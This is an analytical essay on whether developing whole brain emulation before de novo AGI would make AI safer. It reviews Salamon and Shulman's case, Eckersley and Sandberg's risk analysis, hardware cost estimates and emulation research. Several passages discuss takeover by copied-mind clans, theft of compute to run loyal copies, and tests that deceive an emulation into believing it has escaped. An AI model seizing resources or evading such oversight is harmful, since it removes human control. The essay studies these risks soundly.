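# Would whole brain emulation first make AI safer? Shulman and Salamon, Eckersley and Sandberg

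## What brain emulation is, and how the dispute began

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology for copying a person's brain into software. Engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a computer model of its neurons, and run the model. If the model were accurate enough, it would think and act as that person would. The running copy is also called an "emulation", and an older, informal term for the process is "uploading". Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, or even a mouse brain.

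Whole brain emulation is one of several routes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do the full range of human intellectual work. The AI industry has instead pursued de novo AGI, which people design or train from scratch rather than copy from a brain. Brain-like AI (or neuromorphic AI) borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any person. Partial brain emulation is closer to whole brain emulation because it reproduces some of what makes brains intelligent, but it doesn't reproduce a particular person either.

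Whether emulation or de novo AGI arrives first could matter because the first AGI may change the world too fast for anyone to correct a mistake. Anna Salamon argued in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* that this could happen because an AGI's owners can copy it onto every computer they have, run it faster on faster chips, and set it to improving its own design. A de novo AGI would pursue whatever goals its makers had managed to put into it, and she thought that most goals, pursued with that much power, would kill us. An emulation would start out with the goals of a known human being. Her slide at that point showed marching soldiers, so she did not think this settled the matter. She also did not think the world could stop at emulation, because emulated researchers could go on to design AGI faster than biological ones could. The question is therefore whether a world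 that develops emulation first has better odds than one that goes straight to AGI.

### What an emulation needs

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is still the technical starting point. Sandberg and Bostrom, who both worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, drew up this roadmap after a workshop in Oxford in May 2007.

They distinguish emulation from simulation. Suppose a system has a state x(t) that changes by a rule f, which also takes in inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and that it produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if its internal rule is also f, apart from a relabelling of the states. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no copy would track its original forever. In practice,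 the copy need only stay within the range of what the original might have done.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it did not.

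Sandberg and Bostrom name three capabilities that an emulation requires, and all three have to work.

The first step is to scan the brain, and the methods they thought most plausible are destructive. Technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into very thin slices and image each slice under a microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are around 50 nanometres across, and the consensus at the workshop was that the scan would need a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres over the entire brain.

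Software must then turn the images into a working model by tracing every neuron, finding the synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals) and identifying the types of cell. It must also estimate values that the images don't show directly, such as how strongly one neuron drives another. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that engineers can copy a brain without understanding how it produces thought, so long as they know the parts and the local rules by which the parts affect each other. This requires what they call scale separation, meaning that there is some level of detail, coarser than atoms, below which the fine structure makes no difference to behaviour. If brains have no such level, emulation may be infeasible.

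The last requirement is hardware. They estimated that modelling a human brain down to the electrical state of small compartments within each neuron would take about 10^22 operations per second. They projected that a million dollars would buy that much computing power in 2033 if supercomputer trends held, or in 2068 on the slower trend for ordinary computers. They roughly concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if this level of detail is enough. A model that also included the chemistry inside each compartment would need a thousand times more computing power.

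The three capabilities may mature at different times. Computers have a mass market behind them, but Sandberg and Bostrom found only weak drivers and few researchers behind large-scale scanning and inferring function from images. If hardware matures first, there will already be far more computing power than the first emulation needs. This surplus, called a hardware overhang, would let many copies, or very fast ones, start at once. An emulation's speed is measured in subjective time, the time it experiences. At ten times human speed, it experiences ten years in one calendar year.

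### The poll, the talk and the paper

The Oxford workshop deliberately left social consequences aside. Safety came up two years later, at a workshop connected with the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. Salamon reports in a 2011 conference abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, that the "vast majority" of participants in an informal poll thought emulation would allow a safer entrance to AGI. She doesn't give the number of participants or the wording of the question. The poll is evidence of little more than a common intuition among people who already took both technologies seriously.

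Salamon turned the intuition into an argument in a 2011 talk, joint work with Carl Shulman. Both were at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their main argument was that emulated researchers, running fast and under close supervision, could build later AGI more carefully than people could. Salamon was least sure whether anyone could make emulation come first, because emulation research also speeds up brain-like AI.

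Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and Anders Sandberg, the roadmap's co-author, addressed a related question in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, submitted in July 2013 and published in April 2014. They asked whether emulation might itself be catastrophic, and under what conditions. They concluded, among other things, that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, while processors are slow. People who cite the talk as the case for emulation and the paper as the case against it therefore partly misrepresent the paper.

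In those years it was reasonable to plan for emulation arriving before AI. Sandberg and Bostrom had pointed out that emulation had a fairly well-defined goal that might be reached by extending existing tools, whereas nobody had a clear measure of how far AI was from success. They did list AI among the technologies that might overtake emulation. As late as 2014, Sandberg simulated the research inputs in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* and found a significant chance of emulation before 2064, if it is feasible at all.

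### How far emulation has got

There is still no faithful emulation of even the roundworm *C. elegans*, although it has only about 300 neurons and biologists published its connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which, in 1986. OpenWorm, a community project that started in 2011, has a simulated worm that crawls, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals run only from the nervous system to the body. In 2024, BAAIWorm simulated signals in both directions. Its worm senses a chemical in its surroundings and zigzags towards it. The model covers 136 neurons, and its builders checked their single-neuron models against electrical recordings for five of them.

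Researchers don't have enough data about what the worm's neurons do. According to Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, the best recordings cover about half the neurons for a few minutes in worms that cannot move, and under a third in worms that crawl freely. A wiring map alone cannot supply the missing data. When one group stimulated neurons in the worm's head one after another and recorded how the others responded, signals often took routes that the connectome did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses. This casts some doubt on the hope, in the 2008 roadmap, that function could be inferred from a sufficiently good scan. It is also why Zanichelli and colleagues count recording living brains as a core requirement, alongside mapping and modelling.

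Work on the fruit fly has gone better. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a model of about 127,400 neurons from the connectome of an adult fly. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, leaks charge, and fires when it crosses a threshold. The strength of a connection depends on the number of synapses, and whether it excites or inhibits depends on which transmitter the neuron is predicted to use. The modellers had only one free parameter to set.

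They then tested the model on living flies. They used light to switch on 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched whether the fly raised its proboscis to feed. The model had predicted that 11 types would cause this, and 10 did. Of the 95 types it had predicted would not, 4 did. With the true wiring, simulated sugar triggered the feeding neuron in all 100 runs. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths at random, it did so in only 1 run out of 100. So a connectome carries a good deal of information about behaviour, at least for a short reflex. But the model's neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, and the model leaves out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling by which hunger or arousal changes how a circuit responds.

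Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu now works, gave this brain model a body in March 2026. Andregg (2026) announced the result under the title *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*. Two days later, Eon Systems (2026) published a much more guarded technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly*. The system runs in a loop of 15-millisecond steps. Virtual dust or sugar activates the matching sensory neurons, and activity spreads through the model brain. The program then reads the activity of a handful of neurons that carry commands to the body in a real fly, and passes it to controllers that move the limbs. Those controllers had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. Eon's team chose by hand how much a given neuron affects movements such as turning, and they say that the visual activity on display has little influence on what the fly does.

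The walking in Eon's video is therefore poor evidence about the brain. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a few if-then rules in place of the connectome would have produced much the same footage. Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington made a related point by training a system built on the worm's connectome to make a fly's body walk, as The Transmitter reports in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Andregg also credits the fly with 91 percent "behavior accuracy" without saying how he got the number. Ten out of eleven is 91 percent, so he may have taken it from Shiu's proboscis test. If so, the figure covers only one feeding movement, not the fly's behaviour as a whole.

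For AI safety, the most important gap is that this fly cannot learn, because an emulated scientist with the same defect would be no use for research. The fly's synapses never change, and Andregg says it cannot form long-term memories. One milestone in the 2008 roadmap was the emulation of an invertebrate "with learning". Sandberg and Bostrom suggested testing this by training an animal, scanning it, and seeing whether the emulation still responds as trained. Eon's fly could not have acquired the training.

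Bigger brains remain further off. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced in September a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which has over 166,000 neurons and is the largest connectome so far by that measure. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, and the largest piece of one imaged finely enough to show synapses is about a cubic millimetre. Computing power is a smaller obstacle. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University ran a model with 86 billion neurons on some 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of real speed. They demonstrated only the hardware, because they had to extrapolate the model's wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell.

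### The timetable, and the competition

Schons, who led the 2025 report, expects an accurate emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's or a larval fish's, within three to eight years. If that works, he guesses that a mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a first human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says that costs could be ten times as high and that the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years, which would delay it to close to 2100 at the latest.

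Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains to fill in what they cannot measure in one. Salamon used "emulation" to mean copies of specific people, exact enough to keep their behaviour and goals. A generic human model would not meet her definition, and it would lack much of what attracted her to emulation, since nobody would know its character in advance. Copies of specific people would come later than the late 2040s, if at all.

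As of late 2026, de novo AI systems write most of the code at the leading laboratories and have proved major theorems, while Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. Schons took up brain emulation hoping it would make AI safer, but says he is less certain of that now because AI has advanced so quickly.

AI is already speeding up work on emulation. Google's PATHFINDER, a program that traces neurons through stacks of images, cuts human proofreading about eightyfold. Schons doubts that such gains will multiply across the whole pipeline, because much of the work is the slow physical handling of tissue. He may be too pessimistic, but an AI that could do most of the remaining science would be very close to AGI, so emulation would still come second.

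Emulation could now come first only if governments or companies stopped de novo AI short of AGI and held it there for more than twenty years on Schons's central guess, or for forty to seventy if his error bars are right. They would also have to let neuroscientists keep the AI tools that their timetable depends on.

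## Shulman and Salamon: emulated researchers could build AGI more safely

The argument for emulation compares two dangerous routes to AGI, so it can hold even if emulation is unsafe. Salamon presented it in a workshop session in August 2011. The AGI Conference's *Schedule* (2011) allotted the session eighty minutes for eight talks and an introduction. MIRI (2014), formerly the Singularity Institute, released the transcript. The argument is a sketch, with one worked number and no probabilities.

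Salamon argues that business as usual, a world with neither emulation nor AGI, cannot last. She names four lasting outcomes that could follow: human extinction, totalitarianism, a controlled intelligence explosion, and an uncontrolled one. In an intelligence explosion, AI repeatedly improves its own design.

Emulation is not one of the four, since emulated researchers would go on to build AGI. They could also alter themselves. Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", a program too tangled to redesign cleanly. But evolution improved brains by trying variations, and the owners of an emulation could do the same. They could then copy any variation that worked onto every computer they had.

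A world that develops emulation first has to survive the emulations and then still face AGI. Emulation first is the better route if the chance of getting through the emulation period without catastrophe, multiplied by the chance that emulated researchers then build AGI safely, is greater than the chance that AGI goes well without emulation. If AGI has a 50 percent chance of going well without emulation, and the chance of getting through the emulation period is 80 percent, emulated researchers would need a more than 62.5 percent chance of building AGI safely. Salamon gives no such figures. She thought our chances were "probably better" with emulation, and most of her reasons support the view that AGI would be a good deal more likely to go well if emulated researchers built it.

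### Why emulated researchers might do better

Salamon points out in her abstract that a project could use what is already known about human psychology to choose whom to scan, and could design institutions in advance that give emulations good reason to cooperate. Nobody can do the same for a de novo AGI before knowing what sort of mind it will have. This advantage matters most in an arms race, where developers have a reason to drop safety for speed, because safety work they finish beforehand doesn't slow them down during the race.

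A project would also have more control over emulations than any employer has over staff. It could test an emulated person in some situation, restart them from a saved copy and test again, until it knew how they behave in a given role. Salamon illustrated this with a picture of the Panopticon, a prison whose guards can watch any inmate at any time, and acknowledged that the vision is dystopian.

She also expected emulations to coordinate more easily. Copies of one person have less to quarrel about, potentially immortal people may take a longer view, and emulations would already have lived through one radical change in technology, so they might take the next one seriously. This is the weakest part of the case, because it rests on guesses about character and because copies of one researcher would share the same blind spots.

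The most original argument is that computers would seem slower to emulations that think faster than humans. To an emulation running at a thousand times human speed, one day of an AI program's running time would feel like nearly three years. Emulations could therefore watch later, less humanlike AGI closely, with many copies sharing the work. Salamon cited a joke by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. The drop would stop for emulations, because they speed up whenever computers do. She also expected thinking to become abundant relative to computing power, so that emulated researchers would try to understand AGI in depth, whereas today's developers rely on brute force.

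But slow computers also mean slow experiments. Much current AI safety work consists of training and testing models. Emulated researchers would wait subjective years for each result, so they would mostly have extra time for theory.

Salamon conceded several dangers. A government could save emulated people while they held the approved goals and restart them from that point whenever they strayed. A clan of copies of one person could take over, economically or by hacking. Competition could also eliminate values, a worry she took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If employers can engineer job skills separately from the rest of a human mind, they may stop paying for the rest.

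### Four years of lead

The argument depends more on lead time than on anything else. Salamon's example is the nuclear bomb, which the United States had four years before anyone else. If the leader in a race to AGI were also four years ahead, got emulation first, and could run researchers at a thousand times human speed, those researchers would have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures.

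The multiplication is right, but the safety benefit also depends on three conditions. The leader must spend the time on safety, no rival can be close to de novo AGI by another route, and very fast hardware must be available as soon as emulation works. Eckersley and Sandberg count that last condition as a danger. Nobody knows how 4,000 years would affect a human mind.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on the discussion forum LessWrong, allows a check on the speed. It builds on Zanichelli and colleagues, who found that memory and the links between chips limit simulations of mammalian brains more than raw processing power does. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses. The computer has to hold the state of every synapse in fast memory, including the idle ones, which takes a few petabytes (millions of gigabytes). An H100, the Nvidia chip used as a standard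 unit of AI computing, holds 80 gigabytes, so the central estimate is about 20,000 chips for one emulation, with a range of 10,000 to 40,000. At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour.

The limit on speed comes from the way the program runs. It advances the brain in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and all the chips have to finish one step before any of them starts the next. With 20,000 chips, each chip models about 4.3 million neurons and needs roughly 11 microseconds to update them. The faster the emulation runs, the less time there is for each step:

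| Speed relative to a human | Four calendar years become | Time available per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 4,000 subjective years | 0.1 microseconds |
| 100 times | 400 subjective years | 1 microsecond |
| 10 times | 40 subjective years | 10 microseconds |
| 5 times | 20 subjective years | 20 microseconds |

The chips cannot finish even the arithmetic at ten times human speed, but at five times they can, with some time left to exchange signals. So Salamon's 4,000 years become 20, and each subjective hour of thought costs about $8,000.

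Running one emulation for the four years would cost about $1.4 billion. One percent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 20 emulations. At the memo's estimate of $200 an hour for a senior human professional, a project could hire 200 people for the price of one emulation. Over the four years, the emulation would do 20 years of thinking, while each person would do four. The emulation would be worth the money only if the problem needed one mind to think for a very long time and couldn't be split among many people.

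By the same figures, the opposite of Salamon's point about abundant thinking holds, because an hour of emulated thought takes 4,000 chip-hours that a project could use for experiments instead. The project could also use the 20,000 chips to run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

These numbers are uncertain. The author says that the AI model Claude produced most of the appendices, which hold most of the derivations, and nobody has run a brain model of this kind at this scale. The speed limit may also be too strict. Nerve signals take several milliseconds to travel between distant parts of the brain, so chips that model distant parts may not have to exchange signals at every step. A project could also spread the model over more chips, so that each has fewer neurons to update. But at a hundred times human speed, a step lasts about as long as a message takes to cross the network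 and come back. A lead of a few hundred subjective years is perhaps imaginable with great effort, but a lead of 4,000 would need a very different kind of computer.

Hardware will probably be cheaper by the time anyone can emulate a person. If the price of computing, including memory, halved every three years, it would fall about a hundredfold in twenty years, and an hour of emulated thought would cost $80. This would increase the number of emulations much more than their speed, because cheaper chips don't make messages travel faster. The project would get a large staff of researchers working at a few times human speed. That would be useful, but de novo AI would run on the same cheap chips.

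Engineers might also gain speed through distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, here the emulation. The gain could be large, since one well-known estimate of the computing needed to match the brain's abilities is about a thousandth of what a detailed simulation needs. The memo's author expects that a small model could learn to imitate the next few seconds of a person's behaviour at reasonable cost. Imitating how someone's beliefs develop over years is much harder, because the training data would have to come from running the full emulation for years. A distilled copy would also be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, matching what the person does without reproducing the process that makes them do it, and that process was the reason for trusting an emulation.

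### Would emulations keep human values?

A year before the talk, Shulman (2010) described in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* how emulations could lose their values through competition. He starts from the fact that people work much better on some days than on others. An employer could save an emulation at its best moment, copy it for each task, and delete the copy afterward. For short tasks, this might multiply output several times over. The employer could also test teaching methods or brain alterations on thousands of copies, keep the most productive, and delete the rest.

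Most people would object to being deleted, but some would accept it, perhaps because they think they survive as long as a near-identical copy does, or because they believe in a cause. Shulman calls a group of copies that will sacrifice themselves for shared aims a superorganism. As copying drives wages down towards the price of hardware, even a modest advantage in productivity would let superorganisms outbid everyone else for computers. A country that banned superorganisms would fall behind one that didn't. Superorganisms would also be more willing to fight. Ordinary people would see a war that killed 90 percent of the attacker's population as a catastrophe, but a superorganism could replace its losses with new copies.

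A ruler could staff an army and a police force with copies of one reliable mind, and assign a copy to watch each resident. Shulman says this could produce a permanent totalitarian state.

Shulman replies that the same loyalty could prevent the worst outcome, in which unrestrained competition pushes everyone to adopt risky alterations to the mind until nothing we would value is left. Superorganisms could agree to stop this and enforce the agreement by monitoring one another. Whether that would be good for us depends on who the first emulations are, so he recommends selecting, testing and cultivating them carefully. On this view, human values survive if the first emulations are decent people and they hold on to power, which is much less reassuring than the idea that emulations simply have our values.

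The danger depends on emulations being cheap. At $8,000 an hour, there would be no population explosion and no policeman for every resident. If the 2026 cost estimates are right and stay right, much of this danger disappears, along with most of the lead time. If hardware gets a hundred times cheaper, competition becomes a serious problem again before the 4,000 years of lead time are restored.

Emulated researchers might also try to make themselves smarter. They could alter copies of a brain mostly at random, keep those that reason better, and repeat. Nobody would understand the brain well enough to know what else had changed, and selecting for intelligence would not preserve kindness. Salamon warned that brains could quickly become inhuman once people start to edit them. The people involved would also be atypical. Early scanning would probably destroy the brain, so volunteers would tend to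 accept large risks, and anyone who ran such experiments would have to be willing to produce many damaged minds. The result could be a superintelligence with partly human goals. That may well be better than one with alien goals, but it could conceivably be worse than extinction, because humans are also capable of malice.

The best answer is to go slowly. After each small gain, the improved copies could check their values for unwanted changes before anyone altered them again. Testing whether a mind reasons better takes subjective time, so other emulations running at the same speed could follow what was happening. They could also stop after a modest improvement and use it to design a safe AGI. I think this answer is sound for a single careful developer, but it mostly fails if a competitor is close behind, so it again depends on the size of the developer's lead.

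Even without competition or deliberate changes, a copy might not keep its original's values if the model of the neurons is slightly wrong. The memo distinguishes how neurons respond from moment to moment, which seems robust, from the rules by which connections change over hours and days. Patients who lose a good deal of brain tissue can often still think and speak. But common antidepressants alter how people process emotion, and changing one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects cognitive style. An emulation with small errors in its rules for change might therefore seem like the original in a first conversation but drift away over months.

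A good reply to this is that people who take antidepressants usually still love the same people and keep the same principles. Most differences between individuals probably lie in the wiring, so researchers could mostly work out the rules once and use them for everyone. If a copy did drift, its operators could restart it from a saved state, but that would also delete whatever it had learned since. If a project restarted its staff every month, no researcher could accumulate 20 years of understanding, and each new copy would have to rely on its predecessors' notes.

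Commercial pressure makes modelling errors more dangerous. In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, Shulman (2012) expected that the first productive emulations might resemble brain-damaged amnesiacs whom engineers had gradually altered to perform better. A company or state that waited for trustworthy emulations could lose an enormous advantage. He argued that humans could still supervise the untrustworthy ones closely enough to use them in research on better emulations.

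The memo's author doubts that even a perfect emulation would be more trustworthy than an AI built from scratch, since developers will have put far more effort into inspecting and aligning the AI. This is true only if that effort succeeds. Salamon's argument was meant for a world in which it is very hard to give an AGI the right goals, which makes a known human being an attractive starting point. There is little reason to use emulation if alignment goes well.

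### The objection on the emulation's behalf

Most of these safeguards consist of copying someone, testing the copy, and restarting or deleting it. Salamon acknowledged that moral objections might prevent this. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from scans of thousands of volunteers. To check her values, the company makes her believe that she has escaped, watches what she does, erases her memory, and adjusts her brain if it dislikes what she did. Emma is very probably conscious. Bradley and Saad count ten ways the company wrongs her, including deception, brainwashing, confinement and the destruction of many earlier Emmas.

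Bradley and Saad think developers should hold off until they know how to align such a being ethically, but they do not claim that doing so is impossible or even unlikely. The objection doesn't clearly favour de novo AGI, because they also apply it to ordinary advanced AI systems, if those merit moral consideration, though it is harder to dismiss for a copy of a human brain.

A project could look for volunteers who agree beforehand to the tests, restarts and deletions. Shulman's superorganisms would consist of such people. But a copy may change its mind when it faces deletion, and a project that respected this would lose its main way of finding out whether its emulations can be trusted.

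## Eckersley and Sandberg: when emulation would be dangerous

Salamon wanted emulations to think very fast so they would have time to design safe AGI, but Eckersley and Sandberg thought emulation would be safer on slow processors.

Eckersley and Sandberg concluded that the risk probably depends on the order in which the lines of research leading to emulation succeed. They thought emulation would generally be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. It might also be safer if scientists scanned brains before fully understanding them, because there would be more emulations at the start. They were less confident in this second view and said it depended more on the scenario.

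Their other conclusions depend on computer security. Emulation appears comparatively safe if owners can stop thieves from using their processors, but it is more likely to destabilise world politics if processor time is easy to steal. Openness would make emulation safer if the computers that run it can be kept secure, but may be more dangerous if they are deeply and unavoidably insecure. Eckersley and Sandberg saw some reasons to think security is achievable, so they tentatively recommended open scientific methods and open-source software.

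### Slow computers and gradual change

If the first emulation needs a billion-dollar computer to think at human speed, its owner probably can't afford a second. The number of emulations can then grow only as fast as chips become cheaper and more plentiful, which gives governments years to react. If far more computing power is already available than one emulation needs (a large "hardware overhang"), thousands of copies could follow the first within weeks, and no government could keep up with a dispute among emulations that think a thousand times faster than people.

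Sandberg had already worked on this problem with Shulman in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010), which examined a common forecast that cheap computing power would bring human-level AI before 2060. Sandberg (2010) summarised their reply in *Why early singularities are softer*. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 without a comparable gain in machine intelligence, which suggested that progress in AI was limited by a lack of ideas. Extra staff don't speed up ideas much, because each idea builds on the last, so 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten.

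If the ideas needed for AI come early, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer its makers can afford, and an intelligence explosion can go only as fast as hardware improves. If they come late, enough hardware will already exist for the explosion to be sudden. Developers would then have little time to make the AI safe and a strong incentive to neglect safety. Sandberg suggested developing emulation sooner to avoid this, assuming that hardware would be the last thing it needed. He also warned that if emulation had to wait for neuroscience instead, it would have the same hardware overhang.

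Sandberg's 2014 model gives a rough idea of how large that overhang could be. He simulated 100,000 possible futures, randomly choosing for each one how much detail an emulation needs, a computing budget between a million and a billion dollars, how the price of computing would change, and when scanning and neuroscience would be good enough. Emulation arrived once hardware, scanning and neuroscience were all ready. In the runs where it arrived, the median date was 2064, and half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Sandberg described the inputs as largely his own guesses, and the model is now twelve years old.

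He then counted how many emulations a million dollars could run when emulation first became possible. When hardware was the last requirement to be met, a million dollars could run at most one emulation, and sometimes only a thousandth of one. There would also be plenty of warning, since researchers would already be emulating small animals and waiting for bigger computers.

When neuroscience was the last requirement to be met, success could come suddenly in a field that most people had given up on. Computers would have been getting cheaper for decades, so the same money would run far more emulations. In half of Sandberg's outcomes, a million dollars ran fewer than 1,000 emulations, but in the top quarter the number reached several billion. He was unsure how seriously to take the most extreme cases, which occurred when the brain turned out to be unexpectedly simple.

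The order of arrival depends heavily on how he projected computing power:

| Projection | Median arrival | Technology that came last |
|---|---|---|
| Main version: growth levels off | 2064 | Hardware 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% |
| Older data: growth levels off | 2059 | Neuroscience 51%, hardware 32%, scanning 17% |
| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | Usually hardware |

Sudden arrival goes from a minority of Sandberg's runs to a majority when he uses the older data. He thought that these alternatives did not change his conclusions drastically, but they do change the one that matters most for safety. The shares depend too much on the choice of data to support a claim that emulation will probably arrive gradually.

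The model also complicates the advice that sooner is safer. Emulation tended to arrive earlier in runs where neuroscience or scanning came last than in runs where hardware did, so an early date doesn't guarantee a small overhang. If a brain needs little computing power, the surplus may already be large by 2040. The advice makes more sense as a comparison between two dates with the same computing requirement, because finishing the neuroscience ten years earlier leaves ten years less for the surplus to build up.

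By the chip estimates in the previous section, hardware now passes Sandberg's test, because a billion dollars, the top of his budget range, would rent enough chips to run one emulation for nearly three years. Neuroscience and scanning are decades behind. If those estimates are right, emulation is on course to arrive suddenly, and the AI industry adds to the hardware overhang every year by buying chips for its own use.

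This is less alarming than it would have been in 2014, because those chips will be running de novo AI. Their owners would have little reason to switch them to emulations while emulations cost so much more to run.

At a March 2019 workshop held by the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, Sandberg applied the same reasoning to AI. According to Wiley (2019), in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, he wanted to make the dangers of AI appear earlier where possible. He thought the worst case would be AI that works reasonably well and then suddenly becomes unavoidably dangerous. If the danger appears earlier, people can deal with it while the systems are still manageable.

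### Scanning brains before understanding them

Suppose scanning works in 2040 but nobody can turn a scan into a running mind until 2060. Hospitals and laboratories could collect thousands of scans in the meantime, and all of those people could then be emulated at once. If scanning comes last instead, the first person scanned may become the template for every emulation. Sandberg, using his model, also noted that a few brains might then serve as templates for many emulations.

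A varied population of emulations is probably safer than millions of copies of one person. *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), interview notes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives some reasons. Eckersley worried that someone with a dangerous personality, such as a sociopath, could gain power through emulation. He also pointed out that a billionaire who leads people badly will usually build a poor organisation, but an emulation could staff an organisation with copies of itself, all with the same aim. Its capacity might then grow in proportion to its resources, even if they grew a thousandfold.

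But variety at the start might not last. Eckersley also expected that the emulations most eager to copy themselves could come to own everything, even without violence.

A more basic difficulty is that developing scanning first leaves neuroscience for last. In Sandberg's model, that order gives the least warning and could produce an enormous overhang. A project could get variety by building up a large archive of scans, but computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime. This conflict alone would justify holding the second recommendation weakly. If the first emulations are generic models, as Schons expects, they may not be varied anyway.

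### Stolen computers, stolen workers

Today a thief who takes over someone else's processors can use them to send spam or mine cryptocurrency. Once emulations exist, a thief can also use stolen processors to run workers. If the thief copies an emulation that is loyal to them, every stolen machine adds workers they don't have to pay, persuade or train. Some of the copies can hack into more machines, which makes room for more copies.

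A state could do this on a much larger scale. Conquering a country's factories takes an army, and the conqueror still needs people to work in them. If much of a country's workforce and military planning staff ran on computers, an attacker that took over the computers could replace those workers and planners with its own within hours. The victim would lose strength as the attacker gained it, so each side would have a reason to strike first. Eckersley said in 2015 that emulations with reason to fear one another might attack first, and that the attacks could escalate in ways nobody expected.

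If owners can protect their machines, anyone who wants more emulations has to buy or rent more chips. That takes time and money, and rivals can see it happening.

One of the paper's scenarios is titled "The Attacker Always Wins", according to *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a thread on the forum of the science-fiction project Orion's Arm. The thread also contains the objection that if nonhuman AI comes before emulation, it could probably hack or enslave an emulation fairly easily. That objection looks better now than it did then.

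Eckersley told Open Philanthropy that engineers could build computers that keep data encrypted at every level, but that nobody does because such machines are less convenient to work with. Cloud services mostly encrypt data while it travels and decrypt it for processing. An emulation is being processed for as long as it runs, so on ordinary machines its whole mind would be unencrypted in memory.

A case from October 2026 gives some evidence about which side has the advantage. PHP is a programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. As Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*, two flaws in PHP, which researchers named PHP2Shell, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers without logging in, which is a direct way to steal processor time.

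Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reports that the flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade. In 2024 researchers noticed several worrying bugs but couldn't find a way to exploit them, so the bugs stayed in the code. In 2026 a team at Calif, with help from AI, built attacks that worked, and the details leaked before the planned announcement. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October, four days before the fixes came out. Attempts became widespread soon after the fixes, and many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

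Even so, Whittaker judged that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacking, which fits SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI credited frontier AI with finding the flaws before attackers did. OpenAI was only partly right, because people had already seen bugs in 2024, and AI helped show that they were dangerous.

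So widely used software can contain a security hole for ten years, and AI can help turn a harmless-looking bug into a working exploit. In this case, defenders had the exploit first. Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security work at Meta, argued in an interview with ChinaTalk that AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers, partly because it can fix bugs in bulk. But he expects states to turn AI models that anyone can download into cyber weapons, and he compares security inside the leading AI laboratories to that of a "grad student lab". Those laboratories own the kind of computers that could run an emulation.

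A thief could not run a stolen emulation on scattered, hijacked web servers, because the 20,000 or so AI chips that run an emulation have to work in step. The thief would have to take over most of a data centre, which the owner would notice, or copy the emulation and run it elsewhere. Copying it would mean sending the roughly 1.6 petabytes held across the chips, which takes a day and a half over a 100-gigabit connection. At present, an emulation's size protects it better than its software does, but this protection will weaken as hardware improves.

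### Who gains from fast hardware

Salamon's 4,000 years of lead time require hardware that Eckersley and Sandberg hoped would not yet exist when emulation arrived. The two sides disagree about whether the world is safer when one project can suddenly get far ahead, not about how a hardware overhang works, since Shulman and Sandberg had described that together.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* described both benefits and risks of an overhang, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of one part of the book. He thought an overhang would make a single group more likely to end up in control, which he counted as a benefit. But everyone else would have less time to respond, and small projects, which are less likely to care about safety, would have a better chance of winning. A slower change might be easier to control but would be more likely to leave several rival powers,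 which he considered a drawback.

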